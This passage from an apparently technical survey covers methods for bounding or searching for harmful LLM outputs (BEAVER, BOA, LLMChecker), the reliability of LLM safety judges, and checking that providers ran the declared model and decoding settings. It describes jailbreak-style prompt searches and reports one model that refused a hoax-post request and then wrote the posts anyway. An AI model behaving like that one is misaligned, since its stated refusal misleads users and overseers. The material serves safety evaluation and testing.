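The experiments used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks. In the privacy task, an answer of up to 16 tokens fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from a public archive of emails from the company Enron. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file for up to 32 tokens and fails if the result matches a rule for detecting insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model continues a sentence for up to 32 tokens and fails if a classifier called Detoxify scores any prefix of the answer at 0.5 or higher. Each task had 300 prompts that wrapped a request in instructions meant to cause the failure, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

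BEAVER calls a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability of a safe answer is below 90%, safe if the lower bound is at least 90%, and open otherwise. This definition of "safe" is lenient, since the token tree would count as safe even though about one run in 17 gives a harmful answer.

| Model | Average bounds on a non-toxic answer | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open |
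|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The toxicity bounds separate the two Qwen3 models from the other three. The code bounds are less decisive, leaving 40–54% of prompts undecided even though the answers are only 32 tokens long. For the privacy task, the average gap between the bounds was at most 0.043, and BEAVER needed only 15 to 26 passes per prompt.

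Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same limit on forward passes, BEAVER certified toxicity prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the sampling verifier did, counted over all five models. The ratio ranged from 5.4 for Gemma to 23 for Qwen3 30B. On code, the ratio was only 1.2. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same classifications, but the sampling verifier used 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

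The figure of 7.6 depends on requiring a proof from both methods. For toxicity, the limit was 2,500 passes, enough to draw at least 78 answers. If half of those answers were toxic, the chance of drawing them from a prompt that gives toxic answers at most 10% of the time would be less than one in 10¹⁷. For Llama 3.3 70B, toxic answers made up at least 76% of the probability on average. A tester who accepts a confidence interval instead of a proof could therefore identify many of these risky prompts by ordinary sampling, without reading token probabilities.

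BEAVER also did better than the one-sided method of Nazeri and colleagues in a smaller comparison, which used two of the models and 50 prompts per task. On toxicity with Gemma, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky and the one-sided method certified 20. On the other three combinations of model and task, the margin was two to seven prompts. Suresh and colleagues tested their own implementation of the one-sided method, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

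### Long, varied answers

BEAVER can label a finished text safe only if its probability is above the tolerance. If a model can phrase its answer in many ways, each version may be too improbable to be labeled safe, which leaves their combined probability unresolved.

The earlier policy of 200 independent steps, each with a choice between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is an extreme case. Its most probable text has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would make 3,080 forward passes, reach no text longer than 66 tokens and stop with the lower bound still at 0 and the upper bound still at 1. To reach the end of even the most probable text, the tester would have to lower the tolerance below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

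A lower tolerance narrows the gap slowly, as the results for Qwen3 4B on the code task show:

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap | Risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 100 / 24 / 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 104 / 53 / 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 108 / 93 / 99 |

On toxicity, 50 times as many passes reduced the gap only from 0.268 to 0.178. Most of the code prompts settled by lowering the tolerance were safe. This makes sense because BEAVER can sometimes detect harm early but has to follow a safe text to its end.

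Suresh and colleagues illustrate early detection with a toy model that answers a request to list files by writing shell commands. An answer fails if it contains a forbidden command, such as one that deletes files. At a tolerance of 0.08, judging only finished answers takes eight passes and gives bounds of 0.58 and 0.91, so the prompt is open. Rejecting an answer as soon as a forbidden command appears takes five passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83, which makes the prompt risky.

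A tester can validly reject an answer early only if nothing that follows could make it acceptable. This holds for a list of forbidden words, but it may not hold for a judge that reads whole answers, since an answer might quote a false claim and then refute it. In that case the tester must wait for harmful texts to end too, which widens the gap between the bounds.

BEAVER counts an answer as complete when it reaches 16 or 32 tokens, so a "safe" certificate covers only the tokens up to that limit. A model could receive this certificate even if it started with a harmless introduction and supplied forbidden material in its second paragraph.

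### The effect of the decoding policy

The main certificates apply only to sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. BEAVER can verify another decoding policy if it applies that policy's settings before reading the probabilities. For Qwen3 4B on the code task, using temperature 0.7, p = 0.8 and k = 20 reduced the average gap from 0.248 to 0.011, the number of open prompts from 144 to 9, and the passes per prompt from 1,134 to 305. The number of prompts certified safe rose from 53 to 189, while the number of risky prompts barely changed, from 103 to 102. A provider that fixes its decoding policy can therefore get tighter bounds with fewer passes by verifying that policy directly.

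### Certificates for a set of prompts

BEAVER's bounds cover one prompt at a time. To estimate the share of risky prompts in a larger collection, Suresh and colleagues treated the 300 prompts as a random sample from it and calculated a confidence interval from the number that BEAVER classified as risky. This estimate is statistical, although the bounds on each prompt are deterministic.

With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each model. For code, the lower limit is 46% for Llama 3.3 70B and at least 27% for the other models. For toxicity, it is 14% for Qwen3 4B, 26% for Qwen3 30B, and 83–90% for the other three models. The five privacy intervals overlap, so they do not show that any model leaks less than another.

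Because open prompts are counted as not risky, only the lower ends of the intervals are valid limits on the true share of risky prompts. An upper limit has to come from the prompts certified safe. For Qwen3 4B, 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts are certified safe, so at least about 41% of the collection is safe and at most about 59% is risky.

The toxicity collection contains only 5,000 prompts, all combinations of 50 requests with instructions built from templates. At the reported average of 4.2 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could check all of them in about six hours, which would eliminate the sampling error. The result would still not cover requests or instructions outside the collection.

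### Reasoning models

Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning far longer than BEAVER can search. Suresh and colleagues therefore sample a chain, add it to the prompt and bound only the probabilities of the answers that can follow. They tested two models this way on 10 toxicity prompts and 10 code prompts, using 50 chains per prompt.

H for the original prompt is an average over all possible chains, so 50 sampled chains can only estimate it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, puts the error in one direction at no more than about 0.17 with 95% confidence. The choice of chain matters, because with a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 14B, seven of the ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others.

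The method can also test whether the reasoning predicts the answer. In the toxicity task, when the reasoning included a decision to refuse, the answers were risky in only 6 of 103 cases for one model and 9 of 301 for the other. In the code task, when the draft code in the reasoning passed the check, the answers were risky in 11 of 49 cases and 80 of 164. In the cases that Suresh and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so the check had passed unfinished code. These cases are therefore no evidence that the reasoning concealed a dangerous decision or that the model switched from secure to insecure code when it answered.

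The refusals show how varied wording limits what can be proved. BEAVER certified the answers as safe for only 45 of one model's 103 refusing chains and 1 of the other model's 301, because each possible wording of the refusal had a probability below the tolerance.

### Keeping a fixed share at every step

Other methods limit the tree before they search it. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduces LLMChecker, which keeps the most probable tokens at each step until their total probability reaches α or it has kept k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a single "terminal" state, where the search stops, and does not renormalize the kept probabilities. LLMChecker then passes the tree to a standard program that computes the probability of an event, such as the text eventually containing a biased term.

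The value of α gives a guarantee on how much of the distribution the tree covers. Let Cₙ be the total probability of the kept texts after n steps, with C₀ = 1. If every kept text passes on at least a share α of its probability, then Cₙ₊₁ ≥ α × Cₙ, so

C_L ≥ α^L.

With α = 0.95, the tree is guaranteed to cover at least 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 of the total probability after 20 tokens. To guarantee at least 0.95 after 20 tokens, α must be about 0.9974.

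With a cap of k branches, the guarantee no longer applies if the k most probable tokens at a step total less than α. On the token tree with α = 0.99 and k = 2, the first step keeps R and S, which total 0.97. The next step keeps both endings after each, so the tree covers a total probability of 0.97, below the guaranteed 0.99² = 0.9801.

Once the tree is complete, the tester can add up the probabilities of the kept texts to get the actual coverage C, and use that instead of α^L. If the harmful texts among them have total probability h, then H lies between h and h + (1 − C). Here the two harmful texts in the tree give h = 0.0534, so H is between 0.0534 and 0.0834.

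The uncovered probability can be too large for a useful comparison. Gross and colleagues gave two Gemma models the opening phrase of the novel *Lolita* and calculated the probability that the next five tokens would closely match the original, getting 0.06 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.33 for the 7-billion-parameter one. With α = 0.9, the guaranteed coverage is only 0.59, even if the cap of five tokens never applied. The true probabilities could be as high as 0.47 and 0.74, so the guarantee alone does not prove that the larger model is more likely to reproduce the text. In a test of readability over ten tokens with α = 0.6, the guaranteed coverage is only 0.006.

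The texts in these experiments were 2 to 10 tokens long, but some of the trees were very large. A five-token tree for Mistral 7B had about 255,000 states and took roughly 13 hours to build and check.

### Harmful probability behind a refusal

Kapoor and colleagues' Bounded Continuation Analysis builds the same kind of tree but uses the hardware better by processing all texts of the same length together. A judge labels the texts at the ends of the branches, and the score is the total probability of those it labels harmful. The reported settings are α = 0.99, k = 2 and a length of eight tokens. The guarantee would be 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, but it fails wherever the two tokens kept have a combined probability below 0.99, which is probably common.

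Kapoor and colleagues tested four models on 100 harmful requests. None of the models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, but their scores differed by a factor of about 100. The team also measured the highest score over 18 altered prompts per request, and checked how well the scores predicted the outcomes of ordinary sampling:

| Model | Score, original request | Highest score, altered prompts | Rank correlation with sampled harm |
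|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.61 |

The last column uses 100 sampled answers to each of 540 combinations of request and altered prompt, with the answers labelled by a different judge. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the score ordered the combinations exactly as the sampled rate of harm did. The association remained after accounting for differences in how likely each request and each altered prompt was to produce harm.

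These scores are better suited to screening prompts than to bounding H. They aren't proven lower bounds on harm in full answers, because an eight-token text is only the start of an answer, and an opening that looks harmful may still lead to a safe answer. But each score needs at most 255 forward passes, fewer than it takes to generate a single 300-token answer, plus up to 256 calls to the judge. Choosing the highest-scoring altered prompt for each request gave 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as choosing one at random.

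The score is less reliable for selecting a single result from a search. In a separate test, an automated search guided by the score looked for altered prompts that would make a small DeepSeek reasoning model answer harmfully. The search found at least one such prompt in 73.3% of runs, but using the score to select which prompt to return gave a working one in only 31.7%.

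## Judging whether a text is harmful

A Sat result from an oracle, an estimate of the harmful-output probability H, and a proven bound on H all depend on which texts a particular judge labels harmful. If the judge mislabels a text, even a perfect search or a valid proof won't correct the error.

### Four kinds of judge

The tests of BEAVER and BOA used four kinds of judge:

| Kind | Example | How it decides | What it reads |
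|---|---|---|---|
| String match | BEAVER's privacy task | looks for any of 3,294 email addresses | the answer |
| Static analyser | BEAVER's code task | looks for known insecure patterns without running the code | the answer and the code before it |
| Classifier | Detoxify, in BEAVER's toxicity task | gives a score learned from labelled texts | the answer and every prefix of it |
| LLM | BOA's main judge | follows written instructions to score the answer | the request and about 200 tokens of answer |

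A string match or a static analyser applies explicit rules, so anyone can see why it flagged a text. Classifiers and LLMs can recognize harm in words that nobody listed in advance, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

An LLM judge's instructions also define what counts as harm. Lin and colleagues tell their judge to score, from 1 to 10, how fully an answer provides exactly what the user requested, regardless of ethics or law. This measures compliance, which is a reasonable substitute for harm when every request in the test is harmful. But the judge isn't told to check accuracy, so useless advice can score well. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results under two definitions. One counts any harmful assistance, and the stricter one also requires concrete steps or information that makes the harm substantially easier to carry out. The stricter definition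 can't give a higher rate, so published rates are comparable only if their definitions match.

### How a verdict changes as the text continues

Suppose a model must not reveal who committed the murder in a detective novel. The culprit is the gardener.

| Opening | Continuation | Opening alone | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather not spoil it." | "Oh, all right, it was the gardener." | safe | forbidden |
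| "Of course! The murderer is" | "named on the last page, so keep reading." | looks forbidden | safe |
| "It was the gardener," | "or so the inspector wrongly thought in my other favourite novel." | forbidden | safe |

A judge that checks only for a refusal in the opening would wrongly pass the first answer, and one that checks only for an eager opening would wrongly flag the second. A string match for "gardener" would classify both correctly but wrongly flag the third.

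Lin and colleagues report a real case of the first kind. Asked for a series of posts claiming that global warming is a hoax, a model declined, offered a "sample" instead and wrote nine such posts. It then began to list what was wrong with them. It is debatable whether these corrections make the answer acceptable, but a judge that stopped after 200 tokens couldn't consider them, because it would see only the refusal and the first few posts.

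BOA's quick filter allows for answers that open with a refusal and then comply. It looks for refusal phrases in the first two sentences, then searches the whole text for signs of compliance, such as blocks of code, and withdraws the refusal label if it finds any. In BEAVER's toxicity task, Suresh and colleagues fail the whole answer if any prefix is toxic, even if the text that follows condemns it. In the code task, they assume that nothing later in a completion can undo a rule violation.

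### How search magnifies error

Suppose a search can reach only harmless texts, and the judge wrongly flags each one with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false flag after n texts is then 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.1%, the chance is 0.1% for a single greedy answer and about 1% for ten samples. BOA judged an average of 9,726 texts per prompt in its fastest configuration. For that many texts, about ten false flags are expected and the chance of at least one is 99.994%, so a false Sat is almost certain. Keeping the chance below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one safe text in 190,000.

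Missing some harmful texts is less of a problem for a search. If the judge has a 50% chance of missing each harmful text, independently of the others, and the search reaches ten of them, the judge will miss all ten in only about one in 1,000 searches.

When a tester estimates H from random samples, false flags don't accumulate in this way, but they set a floor. If the judge flags 0.1% of safe answers, a prompt with H = 10⁻⁴ will appear to have a harmful-output probability of about 0.0011, however many answers the tester draws. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for this by measuring the judge's error rates on a small set of human-labelled texts. To test whether the true failure rate is below α, the tester compares the judged rate with

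α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α,

where FPR is the share of safe texts that the judge flags and TPR is the share of harmful texts that it flags. With FPR = 2%, TPR = 90% and α = 1%, the judged rate must be below 2.9%. For rare harms the correction becomes expensive, because showing with 95% confidence that FPR is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 human-labelled safe texts without a single false flag.

More computing power does not help with false flags. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies models that try a problem repeatedly until a checker accepts an answer. It explains that extra attempts cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that the checker also accepts. This problem does not arise with a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, but no judge of harmful text comes close to that standard.

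### Agreement with people

Some recent comparisons between LLM judges and people look reassuring. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five LLM judges matched the majority vote of three people on 92.2% of 500 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.82, close to the 0.84 among the people. *Chain of Risk* (2026) also found that LLM judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, but on only 80 examples.

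When most texts are safe, an LLM judge can agree with a human on nearly all of them even if many of its flags are wrong. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a test of AI agents that remember earlier tasks, compared one LLM judge with a human annotator on 855 answers given without using that memory. The two agreed on about 95% of the answers, but the annotator considered 35 of the 114 that the judge flagged to be safe. The judge flagged 4.5% of the safe answers in this set and 16.5% of the safe answers given using memory. An error rate measured on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises measuring it again whenever the model that writes the texts changes.

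Judges can also err in either direction. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, LLM judges flagged too many texts. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found instead that LLM judges missed many harmful answers, while a dedicated classifier flagged too many. Multiplying the classifier's reported success rate by its precision, the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful, lowered the rate by about 16%. This correction does not account for harmful answers that a judge missed.

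According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), LLM judges are better at recognizing explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

### Errors that repeat

BOA's results show that its errors cannot be both independent and as frequent as 0.1%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the search returned no harmful text for 97 of 128 prompts. If it judged about 9,726 texts per prompt, independent errors at that rate would make this result practically impossible. Even if all 31 Sat answers were false, an independent error rate of about one in 35,000 would be enough to produce them.

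That is far below the 4.5% and 16.5% in *Remembering More, Risking More*. The most likely reason is that most of the texts a search finds are plain refusals, which are easy to label, and BOA's filter removes many of them before they reach the main judge. The errors come from particular kinds of text. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies a defence for models that take audio input, compared an LLM judge with human labels on 500 answers and found 43 false flags. All 43 were clear refusals followed by related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a lawful alternative. A search that branches out from a model's refusals could produce many texts like these.

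If errors cluster, fewer prompts get a false Sat, but the false ones are harder to detect. Suppose the average error rate is still 0.1%, but all the errors fall on a tenth of the prompts, where the judge misclassifies 1% of the texts. At most 10% of prompts then get a false Sat, instead of nearly all of them. But a full search on each of those prompts would find about 97 wrongly flagged texts, so a second or even a tenth flagged text would not confirm the Sat if it had the same misleading pattern.

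### Rechecking the witness

Suppose the first judge wrongly flags roughly ten texts for each prompt. If a second judge also flagged 0.1% of safe texts, and its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, it would confirm one of those false flags on only about 1% of prompts. In practice, judges' errors are much more correlated.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) illustrates how little a second automatic judge may add. Its team collected more than 6,400 human labels for answers from four open models, including answers to attacked prompts. A judge called StrongREJECT had already flagged all these answers as harmful. The paper lists 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but the percentages beside those counts, 78% and 22%, are swapped. The counts are probably right, because the paper also says that labels become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale. If so, more than three-quarters of the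 flagged answers were harmless.

Four other judges then labelled a selection of these answers, half of them harmful. Their average accuracy was little better than chance. The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, so this result does not show that judges are useless on ordinary text. It is relevant to rechecking a witness from BOA, however, because one judge has already flagged that text too. The judges also shared their mistakes. On answers that all the others had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%, whereas it would have stayed near 50% if their errors had been independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* likewise warns that adding LLM judges can make a wrong acceptance more likely when they tend to make the same mistakes.

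Several flagged texts are stronger evidence of harm than one, provided the judge doesn't make the same error on all of them. Beyer and colleagues checked whether the higher success rates they got from repeated sampling came from judge errors. The judge's precision was 59% on flagged greedy answers and 54% where it had flagged only one of several samples. After they corrected for these errors, sampling still had a higher success rate than the greedy baseline, because most successful runs contained more than one harmful answer. BOA stops at its first flagged text, so it doesn't collect this evidence.

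A human reader is the better check. BOA's main experiment returned 281 Sat answers across eight models, so someone could read every witness in a few days. If the reader rejects a witness, the search has to continue from where it stopped, because one rejection does not turn Sat into Unsat.

### Sensitivity to the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Versions that differed only in surface wording accounted for most of the variation and moved one model's rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

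Much of this comes from copyright requests, where it is often debatable whether an answer is harmful. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The rate for chemical and biological requests, which are part of BOA's prompt set, varied by 4.3 points. The same models ranked safest and least safe under every version. But these results are for one answer per request, and a slightly more lenient wording could matter more to a search that needs only one flagged text.

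Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording is most accurate. Chen and colleagues cite the experiment as a reason for using three equivalent versions of their judge's instructions. They accept unanimous verdicts and decide the other cases themselves. This reduces the effect of wording, but the three versions run on the same model and could still make the same mistakes.

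### Choosing a judge by its discoveries

Lin and colleagues compared several judges for BOA on Llama 2 7B. With a simple word filter as the judge, the discovery rate was 35.0%. They also tried three LLMs, two of them at two levels of numerical precision:

| LLM judge | Discovery rate at 16 bits | Discovery rate at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 55.0% | 60.0% |
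| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.6% | not tested |

Lin and colleagues chose the 3B Instruct model at 16 bits as the judge because it had the highest discovery rate. But that rate also counts false flags, so a judge that flagged every text would score 100%. A high rate could mean that the judge recognizes more harmful texts, guides the search better or works faster, but it could equally mean that the judge flags more harmless texts. The comparison includes no human labels to distinguish these explanations. They chose the judge's original design for its high agreement with people, but that agreement may not hold after their changes to its instructions or with a different underlying model.

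They also conclude that numerical precision matters, because the chosen judge's rate fell from 70% to 65% when they compressed it to 4 bits. But the Coder model's rate rose from 55% to 60%. These rates would fit a test of about 20 prompts, in which case each change amounts to one prompt.

The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where BOA found harmful answers from Llama 2 for only 7.0% of prompts, or 9 of 128. Even the word filter's rate is five times as high. If the comparison did use 20 prompts, 70% means 14 discoveries, more than in the main experiment with all 128 prompts. The prompts, the settings or the standard for a discovery must have differed, but the paper doesn't specify which or mention the discrepancy.

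A more informative comparison would have people label a sample of the texts BOA visits, both flagged and unflagged. The best judge would be the one that made the fewest errors on those texts, even if it made fewer discoveries.

### What a judge cannot decide

No algorithm can judge every text correctly if the texts include programs and harm depends on what the programs do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters on LLM output. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

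No algorithmic judge can always determine whether a program prints a forbidden word. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q, hides its output and then prints the word. The new program prints the word exactly when Q finishes, so a judge that could always determine whether a program prints the word could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

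The theorem concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines, whose inputs, outputs and memory are limited, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice. The theorem also does not rule out a judge that is right about nearly all the programs it is given. For ordinary prose, the measured disagreements between judges and people matter more than undecidability.

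Glukhov and colleagues' argument about combinations applies to any kind of text. Suppose a model must not reveal when and where a surprise party will take place, but it tells a guest the date in one conversation and the address in another. Each answer is harmless alone, but together they reveal the secret. The judge in the jailbreak oracle problem reads one prompt and one answer, so even correct Unsat results for both prompts would not rule this out. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring, instead of relying on a filter alone.

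Suresh and colleagues accept that harm has no complete formal definition and that the security of code is undecidable in general. They argue that every evaluation has to choose a judge that always gives an answer, and that a guarantee can hold relative to that judge. BEAVER requires the judge to be deterministic, so that anyone with the same model and judge can repeat the calculation. An LLM can be the judge if the tester runs it deterministically, with fixed weights, instructions and decoding policy.

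I find this reply convincing as a defence of the proofs, but it does not make the judge accurate. Suresh and colleagues add, correctly, that if such judges are unreliable, all benchmarking is unreliable. But a search that stops at the first flagged text is more exposed to false flags than an average over random answers. With a fixed judge, such as the address list in BEAVER's privacy task, anyone can check a proof that a model outputs a listed address with a probability above 10%, and anyone who thinks the list is incomplete can name the missing addresses and run the calculation again.

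## Checking a text against its declared seed and settings

The results so far apply to users only if the server runs the declared model under the declared decoding policy. In late August 2025, some of Anthropic's servers did not do so. One of three faults that overlapped that summer caused the stray Thai greetings. Another, in the sampling code, sometimes removed the most probable token before the draw.

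Anthropic traces the dropped tokens to December 2024, when its engineers noticed that their software for TPUs (Google's AI chips) occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precisions and ranked different tokens first, so the engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper error. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

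The fault went unnoticed because it was inconsistent. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic's evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, and the three faults together produced mixed symptoms that looked like random degradation.

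The customer-support agent from the first section shows why a user could hardly have spotted the fault. If the software drops "look up the order", the agent escalates with probability 0.56, asks a question with probability 0.39 and denies the request with probability 0.05. All three actions are also possible when the software works correctly, so no single action reveals the fault. A verifier who knows the seed can detect the fault when the seed selects "look up the order", because any other action is then an error.

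### Why rerunning the model is not enough

A tester who reruns the declared model with the same prompt, settings and seed may get a different text even if the declaration is true. Computers round every intermediate result, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between runs. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240.

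Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes nondeterminism in ordinary text generation to changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, which depends on how busy the server is. He rejects the common explanation that results vary because the many processors in a GPU may finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on a GPU.

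*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a row of four numbers to add. If the batch contains only that row, the GPU program (kernel) splits the work between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, each processor handles whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a user's logits.

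Those last digits can change the text. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3 235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the 103rd, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 continued with "New York City".

The most common text appeared 78 times, so on these figures two honest runs would match at most 7.8% of the time. A verifier who required an identical text would reject at least 92% of honest answers.

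Hardware adds further differences. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, ran the same requests on two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the H100, and found that the logits differed by about 10⁻⁷. None of the results matched exactly, but the comparison covered logits as well as tokens, so it does not show how often the texts differed.

### The cost of exact reproducibility

He fixes this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because they can't always divide the work in the fastest way. In a test with the smaller Qwen3 8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

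LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted these kernels, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% there. The overhead can be much higher. Zhao and colleagues report that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74% in their tests. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%, because all the requests had to use the slower kernels.

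Several projects in 2026 have looked for faster methods. *LLM-42* uses the fast kernels first, then checks the tokens and rolls back where necessary, so the amount of extra computation depends on how many requests need reproducible output. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately and pad every later batch to the same size, which lets them keep most of the fast kernels. This gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. They guarantee identical texts only on the same type of hardware, with the same software and the same division of the model between GPUs. *BlockLock* also fixes the batch size and layout and uses standard kernels.

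A verifier faces a further difficulty. The provider generates tokens one at a time, but the verifier already has the finished text and can process all its tokens in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast. These two ways of computing the same logits may use different orders of addition. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared them at 384 positions, using the deterministic modes of two serving programs and two sets of kernels for the attention step of the model. They counted how many positions had identical logits:

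| Software and attention kernels | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, uses the same kernel settings for every request and comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling cannot change the logits. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's. Qin and colleagues point out that a logit mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since a tiny difference usually leaves the token unchanged. But a verifier who requires identical logits could wrongly accuse an honest provider that runs in a mode labelled deterministic.

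EigenAI, built by Eigen Labs, nevertheless relies on exact equality. The client signs a request that specifies the software, GPU type, decoding policy and seed. The provider publishes an encrypted record of its answer and puts up a deposit. Anyone can challenge the answer during a set period, and a committee then reruns the request on the same type of GPU. If the result differs by even a single byte, the provider loses its deposit.

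The deposit can deter cheating even if challenges are rare. If a false answer earns the provider G, the deposit is S and the chance of a challenge is π, the expected profit from cheating is (1 − π)G − πS. If the deposit is 99 times the gain, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds 1%.

Alves and colleagues report 10,000 identical results on H100s and 1.8% extra latency. These are the company's own figures, from batches of eight requests, so they are hard to compare with the losses in larger systems. The team found that faulty memory could break reproducibility, and now requires error-correcting memory.

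A cryptographic proof could in principle show that the provider ran the right computation, without anyone rerunning it. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and each generated token normally needs its own pass. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

### The Token-DiFR score

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), tolerates small numerical differences instead of trying to remove them. The verifier decides whether the provider followed the specification and numerical noise explains every discrepancy (H₀), or the provider deviated from the specification, for example by using different weights or a different temperature (H₁).

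The verifier first runs its trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the provider's text in one pass. This produces the logits at each position, given the tokens the provider returned before it. An early disagreement therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison of later tokens, as it would if the verifier generated its own text.

The verifier then uses the seed to recreate the random noise of the Gumbel-max trick. For token i with logit ℓᵢ, noise gᵢ and temperature T, it calculates

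zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The verifier would have drawn the token with the highest z. The score of the provider's token is that highest z minus the token's own z.

Here is an example with three tokens at temperature 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | z | Score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| second | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| third | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

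The seed selects the second token, so choosing the first is a discrepancy of 0.3. To a tester without the seed, the first token would look like the most natural answer, because its probability is 57%, against 35% for the second.

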